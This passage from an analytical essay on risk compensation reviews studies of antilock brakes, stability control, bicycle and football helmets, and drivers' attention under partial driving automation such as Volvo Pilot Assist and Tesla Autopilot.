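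NHTSA looked for the same effect on public roads and did not find it. In Ohio, researchers measured the speed of passing cars with a laser and used the license plates to identify those with antilock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at each site, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent twelve commuters identical instrumented cars for two months. Each commuter drove with working antilock brakes for one month and without them for the other. The researchers told them which brakes the car had, in the middle of a list of features, but said the study was about testing sensors. Average speed on the main stretches of road was 66.5 mph in both months. The drivers spent 37% of their miles at least 5 mph over the speed limit with antilock brakes and 42% without.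 Following distances, which the researchers could measure for only half of the drivers, were if anything longer with antilock brakes. Younger and older drivers' speeds differed by about 3 mph, so the instruments could detect a difference of that size between groups.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a small response, but the study also recorded how rarely the brakes' antilock system came on. It did so only 17 times in more than 20,000 miles of commuting. Seven of those times, the driver was braking over a bump or rough pavement, and only one was anything like a panic stop. A commuter may therefore drive for months without feeling the benefit. In a 1998 telephone survey for NHTSA, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had antilock brakes. This may explain why taxi drivers and people who had just practiced panic stops changed their driving and the Ohio commuters did not.

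The crash data also fit poorly with a general increase in recklessness. If people with antilock brakes drove faster and followed more closely, they should have hit other cars and pedestrians about as often as other drivers, or more often. Instead, they caused 37% fewer collisions with other vehicles on slippery roads. The Insurance Institute's study found that cars with antilock brakes were involved in more crashes that killed their own occupants and fewer that killed other people. This is the reverse of what Peltzman's theory predicts for crash protection such as padded dashboards. Compensation could produce this pattern if the brakes mainly led drivers to take curves faster, but an Australian study by Delaney and Newstead (2004), which Vrolix summarizes, found that cars with antilock brakes left the road 24% more often on straight sections and 35% more often on curves.

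Another explanation is that drivers misused the pedal. They had learned to pump their brakes on slippery roads, which defeats an antilock system. The pedal also vibrates noisily when the system comes on, which may startle a driver into letting go. Many drivers also brake too gently. When NHTSA pushed a foam car into the path of people driving on a dry test track, 69% did not press hard enough to activate the system or lock the wheels. The British transport laboratory TRL found an increase in accidents among older men and women in cars with antilock brakes, even when they knew about the brakes, and mentioned physical strength as one possible reason.

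Misuse fits the timing, because it should have become rarer as drivers learned to use the brakes, and the increase in run-off-road crashes did shrink. Compensation should have persisted, or grown as drivers came to trust the brakes. Harless and Hoffer (2002) found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, these drivers were in 64% more fatal crashes than expected with antilock brakes, while sober drivers were in 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998, the increase among drinking drivers had disappeared. Harless and Hoffer thought drinking drivers had been especially slow to learn about the brakes. However, misuse alone does not explain why collisions fell while run-off-road crashes rose, because a driver who pumps the pedal also takes longer to stop behind another car.

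Steering explains this better. A frightened driver who sees a car stopped ahead may brake as hard as he can and wrench the steering wheel to one side. With ordinary brakes, the front wheels lock, so the car doesn't turn and he hits the stopped car. If he does exactly the same thing with antilock brakes, the car turns where he steers it and may hit a tree instead.

Even moderate steering can be too much, because braking and cornering draw on the same grip. If braking uses a fraction p of what the tires have, the fraction left for steering is at most

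√(1 − p²)

so a car that is using 90% of its grip to brake has about 44% left to turn with. On a wet road the total is small to begin with. A driver who asks for more than this starts to slide sideways, and antilock brakes do not correct a slide that comes from steering. Kahane and Dang found the largest increases where we would expect them on this account. Fatal crashes in which the side of the car struck a fixed object, usually after a skid, rose by 30% overall and by 85% on slippery roads.

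NHTSA's experiments only partly support this explanation. Drivers in a simulator and on test tracks steered too much to avoid a sudden obstacle, but few left the road. However, they were supervised volunteers, and fatal crashes often involve people who are drunk, tired or going much too fast.

Other changes to the cars could also explain the increase in run-off-road crashes, because manufacturers made some models sportier or more powerful in the year they added antilock brakes. Kahane and Dang tested this by including models that had dropped antilock brakes as standard equipment. Run-off-road crashes on slippery roads were more common with antilock brakes in these models as well, so other changes to the cars are unlikely to be the main cause.

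Kahane and Dang say they are "still unable to provide a convincing explanation" for the increase. The steering account seems to fit most of the evidence, with misuse of the pedal adding to the problem in the early years and some compensation by people who knew their brakes well. If we blamed compensation for the entire gap between the 10 to 15% that researchers had predicted and the 1% that Kahane and Dang measured in fatal crashes, the offset share would be over 90%. But drivers who pumped the pedal or swerved in a panic had not changed their behavior in response to the brakes. They were following old habits that had different results with antilock brakes.

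### Who buys the brakes

As with seat belts, people who choose antilock brakes may differ from those who don't. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering tried to account for this in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, which follows 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. During that time, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with antilock brakes.

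The study jointly estimates whether a driver has an airbag, whether he has antilock brakes, whether he has a collision, and whether anyone is visibly injured in it. The model allows unobserved traits, such as caution, to affect all four. To separate the effect of the equipment from drivers' choice to have it, Winston and his coauthors used two factors that should affect crashes only through the equipment: insurance discounts for it, and whether the driver had owned another car with it. Cohen and Einav used belt laws in the same way.

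They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have both devices, and that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. Cautious drivers have the least risk to remove, so they could cancel the gain by driving only a little more aggressively.

The attempt to model the choice is an improvement, but the conclusion goes well beyond the data. The original sample contained only 32 accidents with possible or evident injuries, and the estimates are extremely imprecise. For someone with about a 2% chance of a collision each year, the result for antilock brakes is compatible with anything from a cut of two thirds to almost four times as many collisions. A footnote in the study says that the estimate for airbags can't rule out partial or complete offsetting, but the estimate is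 also compatible with no offsetting. The study didn't measure how fast anyone drove, so the faster trips are an inference from the lack of an effect.

Using previous ownership is also questionable, because a driver who had antilock brakes on another car may well have bought them out of the same caution that keeps him out of crashes.

If cautious people buy antilock brakes more often, the increase in run-off-road crashes is harder to attribute to the kind of people who bought them. Buyers' choice also matters less in the NHTSA and Insurance Institute studies, which mainly compared the same models just before and after the brakes became standard, when new-car buyers got them regardless of preference.

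### Stability control and motorcycles

Electronic stability control uses the same hardware as antilock brakes and adds sensors for the steering angle and the car's rotation. It estimates where the driver is trying to go and brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power if the car is not following that path. Unlike antilock brakes, it can act before the driver brakes, and it can stop a skid before the driver notices it.

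Kahane and Dang cite a 2007 NHTSA evaluation which found that stability control reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars and 70% in light trucks and vans, compared with the same models with antilock brakes alone. If antilock brakes raise such crashes in cars by 9% and stability control then cuts them by 36%, the combined effect is 1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70, a reduction of 30%. Stability control alone reduced fatal crashes of all kinds by 14% in cars and 28% in light trucks and vans. These were early estimates, from the models that had the system by 2004. The US government later required it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2011, and NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2008–2010* (2012) estimates that it saved 863 lives in 2010.

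Drivers evidently did not cancel these gains, perhaps because stability control gives them little to respond to. It does not shorten an ordinary stop, and someone who never skids may never notice it. But it also has a larger engineering effect than antilock brakes and requires no skill from the driver. We can't tell from comparing the two devices which of these differences matters most. Nor can we tell why cars with antilock brakes ran off the road, because stability control corrects a skid whether the driver entered a curve too fast or swerved in a panic.

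Motorcycles help separate these reasons, because riders can feel antilock brakes at least as well as car drivers can. If a motorcycle's front wheel locks, the rider will probably fall within about a second, and many riders are therefore afraid to use the front brake fully. Antilock brakes remove most of that danger in a straight line. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared motorcycles with optional antilock brakes to the same models without them. He found 37% fewer fatal crashes per registered motorcycle in 2011, and 22% fewer in a 2022 update. Riders who pay extra for the brakes are probably more careful than average, so the true effect may be smaller.

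Antilock brakes have done more to protect motorcyclists than to prevent fatal car crashes, even though riders can feel the benefit too, so feeling a benefit is not enough to make people offset it. The difference seems to arise in emergencies. With antilock brakes, a rider who grabs the brake in fright stays upright, whereas a car driver who brakes and swerves may leave the road.

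## Helmets, felt protection and the reactions of others

Drivers can see a cyclist's helmet, so it could change how they behave as well as how the cyclist rides. Arguments about helmets tend to mix up three claims. The first is risk compensation, in which wearing a helmet makes a cyclist ride more dangerously. The second is that people who choose to wear helmets already differ from other cyclists, just as the first drivers to wear seat belts were already careful. The third is that drivers treat cyclists who wear helmets differently.

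If helmets make people reckless, handing them out will cause crashes. If reckless or careful people are just more likely to choose helmets, handing them out won't change how anyone rides, even if helmet use and riding style are strongly correlated. And if drivers take less care around cyclists in helmets, a cyclist who puts one on can ride exactly as before and still be in more danger.

| Claim | How to test it |
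|---|---|
| A helmet changes how its wearer rides | Compare the same cyclists with and without one, or let chance decide who wears one |
| Helmet wearers are a different kind of cyclist | Compare people who choose helmets with people who don't |
| Drivers treat the wearer differently | Vary the helmet, keep the riding the same, and measure what drivers do |

Comparing people who chose helmets with people who didn't is much easier than running an experiment, because it needs only a survey or a file of police reports. Unfortunately, people often treat the result as evidence about whether helmets make anyone reckless.

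### What the 23 studies measured

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, searched five databases and found 23 studies with original data on helmets and risk. Eighteen found no support for a link between helmet wearing and riskier behavior, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmeted cyclists behaved more safely than those without helmets.

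Few of the 23 studies could have detected risk compensation, so their results are not decisive. Eight were surveys and eight used crash records. Of the seven experiments, only three measured how the same people cycled both with and without a helmet. The reviewers acknowledge these limits, and also acknowledge that researchers have often had to use stand-ins for risk, such as speed.

One of the surveys covered 112,843 schoolchildren. Those who didn't wear helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale of drinking, smoking, skipping school and bullying. This is evidence about which children wear helmets, but not about how the others would behave if their parents made them wear one.

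The crash records have the same limitation. In San Francisco, 37% of helmeted cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles were at fault, compared with 55% of those without helmets. In New South Wales, injured cyclists without helmets were more likely to have been drinking or to have disobeyed a traffic signal. But helmets were already compulsory there, so riding without one was itself a traffic offence.

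Helmet wearers aren't more careful in every respect. In a Norwegian survey of 1,504 bicycle owners, they committed fewer traffic violations but were more likely to be fast cyclists. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites a more recent study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they didn't.

These differences can make a helmet law appear to cause risk compensation. If slow, leisurely cyclists give up cycling when helmets become compulsory, the ones who remain will be faster on average, and injuries per cyclist may rise even though nobody rides differently. The Norwegian researchers thought such a change in who cycles was a more likely reason than risk compensation for the apparent failure of helmet laws.

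Esmaeilikia and colleagues also argue that helmets are probably more effective than crash studies suggest, because their wearers are more cautious and so crash less. I don't think this follows. If wearers crash less because they are cautious, they would presumably crash less than other cyclists even without helmets. Crash studies may even overstate the benefit of helmets if careful cyclists, like belted drivers, have milder crashes.

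One study that the reviewers left out of their count, because it had not gone through peer review, had a better design than many they included. Observers watched adult cyclists in New South Wales before and after the helmet law, as Lund and Zador did with drivers in Newfoundland. Helmet use rose from 25% to 77%, and cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often than before. Most of the new wearers had put on a helmet because they had to, so this is reasonable evidence against a large increase in rule-breaking. (Some of the worst rule-breakers may have stopped cycling instead.)

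A later review of meta-analyses, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, is more cautious. It cites Høye's argument that people who choose to wear helmets often ride more safely in general, but reports that it remains unclear whether helmets' effects on behavior increase or reduce injuries.

### The same cyclist with and without a helmet

The three experiments that compared the same people with and without a helmet all took place in Norway. According to Esmaeilikia and colleagues, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) had 35 people in Oslo ride 400 meters downhill. Regular helmet wearers rode more slowly without one and said they felt less safe. Those who did not usually wear one rode no differently. Fyhri and Phillips (2013) tested 27 people, who steered with one hand to make any effect easier to see. Regular wearers again rode faster with a helmet than without, and heart-rate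 measurements suggested that riding without one put them under more strain. Non-users again showed no change.

The experimenters took both results as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues object that the effect goes in the wrong direction, since people who become more careful without a helmet don't necessarily become more reckless with one.

The objection is a good one for new wearers. Laws and campaigns target people who don't wear helmets, and in these experiments such people did not speed up when they put one on. But the objection doesn't explain why habitual wearers ride faster with their helmets than without. Perhaps they sped up gradually over the years as they came to trust the helmet, so that compensation is real but slow. Or perhaps they always rode at this speed, so the helmet has added no danger, and they now slow down without one because they feel exposed,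 much as David Henderson slowed down when his daughter took off her seat belt.

Fyhri and colleagues (2018) looked for slow compensation by giving 31 cyclists who did not use helmets time to get used to one. The cyclists rode 2.4 km downhill with and without a helmet, wore one on another route during a break of one and a half to two hours, and then repeated the test. After the break, their speeds with and without the helmet differed by only 0.3 km/h, with a margin of error from −0.9 to 1.5. This is more evidence that new wearers don't respond much at first. But two hours is too short to show what years of habit might do, and ruling out slow compensation would require following new wearers for at least a season.

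Studies of everyday cycling last longer, but the researchers don't control who wears a helmet or when. In Germany, researchers fitted sensors and cameras to the bicycles of 76 people for four weeks. The cyclists went faster on their 1,902 trips with a helmet than on their 1,514 trips without one, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for trip length and other factors. Apparently people put on a helmet for longer rides, which tend to be faster anyway. Comparing cyclists with themselves therefore doesn't rule out self-selection if they choose which trips to wear a helmet on.

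In Bordeaux, Messiah and colleagues (2012) observed 1,798 people who borrowed bicycles during a helmet campaign. Men with helmets averaged 19.2 km/h and men without them 16.8 km/h, but the difference appeared only in areas where average speeds were low, and not at all among women. The campaign had given free helmets to some borrowers at random. If the researchers had compared the speeds of everyone who got a free helmet with the speeds of everyone who didn't, they could have avoided self-selection. Instead, they compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who didn't, so fast riders may simply have been keener on helmets. (With 85% of the cyclists riding bareheaded, the better comparison might not have detected much.)

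A small increase in crashes could still matter, because a helmet protects only the head. If a helmet halves the number of head injuries in crashes, and a third of cyclists' serious injuries are to the head, it prevents one serious injury in six. Cyclists would then have to crash twice as often to cancel the benefit for head injuries, but only 20% more often to cancel the reduction in all serious injuries. The Norwegian experiments measured speed, not crashes, so they can't rule out a 20% increase in crashes.

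### A helmet at the computer

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet could make people take risks that it does nothing to reduce. They told 80 people that the experiment tracked eye movements, and randomly assigned each to wear a fake eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The participants then pumped up a balloon on a computer screen. Each pump earned imaginary money, but the balloon could burst on any pump from the first to the 128th, and they then lost what they had earned from it.

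People in helmets averaged 40 pumps on balloons that did not burst, compared with 31 for people in caps. The helmet group also scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet had brought safety to mind without people realizing it. They argue that this challenges Hedlund's condition that people compensate only for protection they know about, but people wearing a bicycle helmet presumably know what it is for.

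Esmaeilikia and colleagues point out that the experimenters knew who was wearing what, and that the task had nothing to do with cycling. They also note that psychologists regard sensation seeking as a stable trait, which a few minutes in a helmet should not change. This seems to me the most serious problem, because participants filled in the sensation-seeking questionnaire only once, after the headgear was on. If the trait is stable, the helmet group must have contained more sensation seekers from the start, and that could also explain the balloon result. A difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 experiments, but testing a second sample would be more informative than arguing about it.

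Even if the effect is real, the people in helmets may not have behaved worse. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump, the best strategy is to stop after 64 pumps, and both groups stopped well short of that. Someone who always stops at 40 will earn, on average, about 17% more than someone who always stops at 31. Taking more risk was therefore good judgment on this task, though it might not be on a bicycle.

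The Norwegian non-users, who knew they were wearing helmets and were riding bicycles, did not take more risk. Gamble and Walker suggest this may be because those cyclists rode both with and without helmets and were aware of the comparison. That is possible, but the bicycle experiments are better evidence than the balloon task for predicting what cyclists do.

### How much room drivers leave

*Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (Walker, 2007) examined how drivers respond to a cyclist's helmet. Walker hid an ultrasonic distance sensor on his bicycle and rode 320 km in the English cities of Salisbury and Bristol. Every few kilometers, he changed whether he wore a helmet and how far he rode from the edge of the road. On average, the 2,355 overtaking vehicles he recorded passed 8.5 cm closer when he wore the helmet, at about 1.52 meters instead of 1.61. A bus and a truck also hit him, both times while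 he was wearing the helmet.

Walker thought that drivers use a cyclist's appearance to judge how predictably he will ride. An earlier British study had found that drivers often consider helmeted cyclists more serious and sensible. Walker also rode up and down one road with and without a long wig, and drivers left more room when he looked like a woman from behind. If he was right, drivers leave helmeted cyclists less room because they expect them to ride more predictably, and not necessarily because the helmet protects the cyclist's head.

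Part of the 8.5 cm comes from where he rode. Vehicles left the most room when he was closest to the edge, and 35% of the overtakes without a helmet happened there, compared with 21% of those with one. Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalyzed his data and allowed for riding position, vehicle size and city. The difference shrank to 5.8 cm but was still statistically significant.

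They then asked whether a helmet made drivers more likely to pass within one meter. This table uses their counts to give the share of vehicles that passed closer than various distances. An odds ratio above 1 means that close passes were more common with the helmet, after the same adjustments.

| "Close" means under | With helmet | Without helmet | Odds ratio (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.01 (0.33–3.11) |
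| 1.0 m | 5.2% | 4.1% | 1.13 (0.76–1.68) |
| 1.5 m | 50.8% | 43.0% | 1.21 (1.02–1.44) |
| 2.0 m | 90.4% | 85.1% | 1.46 (1.13–1.89) |

The difference is statistically significant with a threshold of 1.5 or 2 meters but not with a threshold of one meter, and Olivier and Walter, using the one-meter threshold, concluded that helmets are not associated with close passing. The results differ mainly because only 109 of the 2,355 vehicles came within one meter, which makes the estimate at that threshold very imprecise.

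Suppose the helmet brought every vehicle 5.8 cm closer. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, the share passing within one meter would rise from 4.1% to about 5.7%, an odds ratio of about 1.4. This is well inside the margin of error that Olivier and Walter found, so their result is consistent with the helmet affecting close passes as much as all the others, and also with it not affecting them at all. They calculated that a researcher would need about 14,000 overtakes, six times as many as Walker recorded, to have a good chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.22 at one meter.

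Olivier and Walter also argued that Walker had collected too much data, mistakenly claiming that this increased the risk of a false positive. With the usual test, that risk is 5% whatever the sample size. A large sample can reveal differences too small to matter, so the question is whether 5.8 cm matters. When Olivier and Walter drew smaller samples from the data, the effect of the helmet was often no longer significant, as we'd expect for any small effect.

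In their reply, *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019), Walker and Robinson reported that the helmet had shifted passing distances by 0.23 standard deviations toward the rider. They also objected that the reanalysis discarded most of the information by sorting vehicles into "close" and "not close", lacked statistical power, and would have reached the opposite conclusion with a slightly different threshold. The table supports these objections, though it is debatable whether a half-meter change in the threshold is slight.

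The law doesn't settle which threshold is right. The University of Bath's *Improving the safety of bicyclists* reports that Australian campaigners used Walker's research as the starting point for a one-meter rule, with 1.5 meters on faster roads. Austria requires 1.5 meters in towns and 2 meters outside them. *A Sensor-Based and GIS-Linked Analysis of Road Characteristics Influencing Lateral Passing Distance* (Fian, Hauger and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 40% of drivers left the required distance in towns and about 19% did so outside them. A car passing at 1.4 meters does not by itself endanger a cyclist, and passing distances alone can't show whether more vehicles hit cyclists.

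The closest passes are little help in judging whether a helmet affects how closely drivers pass. Olivier and Walter found only two under half a meter, both when Walker was bareheaded. He was wearing the helmet in both of the collisions he had removed from the data, so the four closest encounters are split evenly between helmet and no helmet.

The harm that closer passing could do is limited, however. Walker cites a British survey of almost 5,000 cyclists in which collisions with overtaking vehicles made up less than 4% of the accidents that cyclists reported. He also cites official records for the same region, where the share was almost 13%. Even if helmets doubled these collisions, total accidents would rise by less than 4%, or by about 13% among accidents that reach the police. All crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit of a helmet that halves head injuries. The margin is narrower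 for deaths, because these collisions were the largest single cause of death among cyclists in London.

Walker's own riding may have affected the 5.8 cm result. He was the only rider, and he knew when he was wearing the helmet and what he expected to find, so he may have ridden a little differently without meaning to. *The influence of a bicycle commuter's appearance*, a later experiment with 5,690 overtakes and various outfits, also casts doubt on his explanation. Drivers gave a "novice cyclist" the same room as a cyclist in sports clothing, and only a jacket that mentioned the police and video recording changed the average distance. Drivers may still respond to helmets, but probably not because they are judging the rider's experience.

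### Skiing and football

The evidence from ski slopes resembles that from cycling. Shealy and colleagues measured speeds on American slopes in 2005 and found that helmeted skiers and snowboarders went about 5 km/h faster than those without helmets. As in Bordeaux, this could mean that helmets make people go faster or that fast skiers buy helmets. When Scott and colleagues (2007) asked skiers and snowboarders about their own behavior, they found no sign of risk compensation among helmet wearers.

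American football gives a much clearer example. Hard helmets and face masks let players tackle by ramming an opponent with the top of the head, which would have been foolish without a helmet. The helmet protected the skull but not the neck, and some players broke their necks. High schools and colleges banned the technique in 1976. Players kept wearing helmets, and cases of permanent quadriplegia fell from 34 that season to 5 in 1984, according to a national register of these injuries kept by the surgeon Joseph Torg.

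A football player gains more from hitting harder than a commuting cyclist gains from riding slightly faster. The player can also feel right away that his helmet lets him hit harder, while the cyclist feels no effect from his until he falls off.

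## Driver assistance and the withdrawal of attention

Someone can own a car with automatic emergency braking for years without feeling it work, because the system brakes only when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Lane departure prevention also acts only for a moment, to steer a drifting car back between the lines.

*Partial driving automation* works for as long as the driver leaves it on. It combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The car then steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver must keep watching the road and take over when the system meets something it can't handle. Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot are examples. (Adaptive cruise control on its own also runs continuously, but it leaves the steering to the driver.)

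Carmakers often sell emergency systems and partial automation together, and both are called driver assistance, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### What the driver gains

Partial automation meets all of Hedlund's conditions for compensation. Drivers notice it constantly, it takes over work that used to occupy their eyes and hands, they usually have something else they would like to do, and only the car monitors them. They can compensate by reading a message instead of driving faster.

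Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that most of these systems work mainly on limited-access highways, which are the easiest roads to drive on. This makes the problem worse, because drivers already have little to do there and the systems leave them with even less.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on his attention. Suppose that an unaided driver fails to deal with one hazard in 10,000, and that a system handles 99% of hazards without him. If he deals with the remaining 1% as reliably as before, he will crash 99% less often. If he misses one in a hundred of them, the whole benefit is gone, and if he misses two in a hundred, he will crash twice as often as he did without the system. (The numbers are invented. The hazards that defeat a system may also be harder than average for the driver, which would make the result worse.)

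A better system can make up for more inattention, but it also gives the driver less reason to pay attention, because he may go months without having to intervene. Each time he looks away and nothing happens, he learns that looking away was fine, much as Näätänen and Summala thought drivers learn to take curves faster. Telling drivers to stay alert may not be enough. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (2023) in which drivers using partial automation turned to other activities and then did not recover when the automation failed, although the experimenters had told them to watch for such a failure.

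### Four weeks in a Volvo

Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT's AgeLab lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston, for four weeks each, between 2016 and 2019. They trained the drivers to use adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, then asked them to drive as they would in their own cars. Cameras recorded when the drivers were using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling an object. The analysis covers about 139 hours on limited-access roads.

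Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The first update made the steering assistance available more continuously. The second added more insistent reminders to hold the wheel. This table gives the percentage of time that drivers were distracted and the hours each group drove with Pilot Assist.

| Group | Period | Driving manually | With Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
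|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers, before the updates) | Weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| | Weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers, after one update) | Weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| | Weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers, after both updates) | Weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| | Weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Only the nine people in group C were distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on. Groups A and B began cautiously and were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second half of the month they were more distracted with it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the press release on the study, says that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the first two weeks this was true only of group C.

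Distraction grew in groups A and B, as we would expect if people come to trust the system, but the evidence comes from very little driving. Group B's ten drivers together used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks and were distracted for about nine of those minutes. One driver eating a long meal could account for much of that distraction. Group A's results also don't independently support IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, which reported the same pattern earlier using an earlier version of the group's data.

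Group C drove far more with the system, so its figures are more reliable, though one or two of its nine drivers could still have a large influence on them. The difference from manual driving was statistically significant in the first two weeks but not in the last two. This group had the most insistent reminders and was the most distracted, and it is unclear why its drivers were so distracted from the start. They had newer software, but the researchers had also recruited them for their highway driving and given them training that put more emphasis on the system's benefits. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that frequent highway driving, where the system works well, may have led them to adapt sooner.

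When group C used adaptive cruise control without lane centering, they were distracted 18 to 19% of the time, much the same as when driving manually. That share rose to about a third only when the car also steered. This suggests that drivers turn to other things mainly when they no longer have to steer, but they also chose when to switch each system on. Someone who wants to eat breakfast may turn on Pilot Assist first, in which case the system changes when he eats during the drive but not necessarily how much he eats while driving.

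People in group C spent 9% of their total driving time holding a phone but only 0.5% manipulating one. Holding a phone is probably much less dangerous than typing on it, though it is not harmless.

### What the steering wheel can measure

In the other study, Mueller and colleagues lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. Over a month they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles.

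Autopilot could not measure their attention. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but at the time Autopilot did not use them for monitoring. It relied on a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor registered too little force, the car began a series of warnings with up to four stages. The timing varied, and the car sometimes skipped the middle stages:

1. A small gray icon of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light appeared on the central screen, without a sound.
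2. After up to about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and a tone sounded.
3. Two tones followed.
4. The tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The driver could stop the warning sequence without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk. Drivers nudged the wheel in about two thirds of cases, sometimes with a knee. Almost all warnings (98%) ended at the silent first stage, after about three seconds on average.

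The sensor also raised many false alarms. In 52% of the first-stage warnings for which the video was clear enough to judge, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but evidently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Because the warning appeared on the central screen, it also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before a first-stage warning, but for only 56% of the time it was showing.

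Over the month, the drivers learned the warning sequence. First-stage warnings rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while warnings that escalated fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers were no faster to put a hand on the wheel after a warning, but once it stopped, they took their hands off again about a second sooner than in the first week. Around first-stage warnings, the share of time they spent looking away from the road rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent doing other things.

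Warnings to drivers with no hands on the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles, which we calculated by combining the warning rates with the share of warnings that began with a hand on the wheel. That share fell from 80% to 43%. Drivers learning how much force the sensor needed could explain part of the change, since fewer of those holding the wheel would get warnings and a larger share of the remaining warnings would go to people with their hands off. But the increase in hands-off warnings is far too large to come only from fewer false alarms.

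The drivers had adapted to what the monitor measured. Tesla's engineers used steering force as a sign of attention, which is reasonable when drivers don't know it is being measured, because people who are steering are usually watching the road. Once drivers know, they can nudge the wheel without paying attention. They don't have to keep track of time, because a light and then a tone signal when the next nudge is due. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if you train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "then that's exactly what they'll do".

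A driver who uses his hands to apply a slight force to the steering wheel when prompted is not defeating the monitor, because he is doing what the prompt requires. Some Tesla owners go further and have told interviewers that they deceive the sensor. Complying with the monitor also differs from ordinary risk compensation, because a driver may put down his phone to avoid a lockout without thinking about danger.

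The monitor was still useful. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, so drivers evidently didn't want to lose Autopilot. They replaced some long lapses in attention with more frequent short ones, which is probably an improvement if the total time doesn't grow too much, since a driver who looks away for longer is more likely to miss a hazard. But the threat of a lockout worked better on some drivers than on others, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Owners do not seem to reject such measures on principle. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey in which most of those who had received attention reminders found them helpful, and most respondents said lockouts would make them feel safer once the purpose was explained.

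### What the cameras could not record

Neither study covers enough miles to show whether the drivers became more likely to crash. Together they include about 21,000 miles of assisted and unassisted driving. Americans have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so the studies would have to cover about 25 times as many miles before we would expect even one crash. On highways, which are safer than other roads, they would have to cover more.

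In the Tesla study, analysts coded only what drivers did during warnings and in the ten seconds before and after them, so, like a study limited to crashes, it misses the rest of the driving. Someone who learned to nudge the wheel before the light came on would drop out of the data, however little he watched the road. We therefore don't know what share of a whole trip drivers spent on other things, or how that share changed. The study also had no group without reminders, so it can't show how drivers would have behaved without them.

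A driver who glances at his phone with Pilot Assist on is probably safer than if he did so while steering himself. Partial automation could therefore make distracted driving less dangerous but more common, and only crash data can show which effect is larger.

### Fewer crashes with emergency systems

Three recent studies of crashes and insurance claims are much more encouraging, but they mostly concern the emergency systems.

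In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) linked the cars registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 to the state's police accident reports. Carmakers often introduced driver assistance on one trim, or equipment level, before another, so the researchers could compare changes in the accident records of very similar cars. The top trim of the Acura MDX, for example, got it in 2015, the middle trim in 2018, and the basic trim not at all during the study. Two of the researchers had earlier concluded that drivers traded away the benefits of airbags and antilock brakes, so they were unlikely to overlook offsetting behavior.

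PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, has far more data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with crash reports from 16 states. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, used insurance claims instead. Its *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) compares claims for Mazdas that have various equipment packages with claims for Mazdas that have none.

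| Study | Systems covered | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maheshri and colleagues | Emergency braking, lane and blind-spot systems, adaptive cruise control | 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents, 11% fewer multivehicle accidents, 32% fewer fatal single-vehicle accidents |
| PARTS | Automatic emergency braking | 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead |
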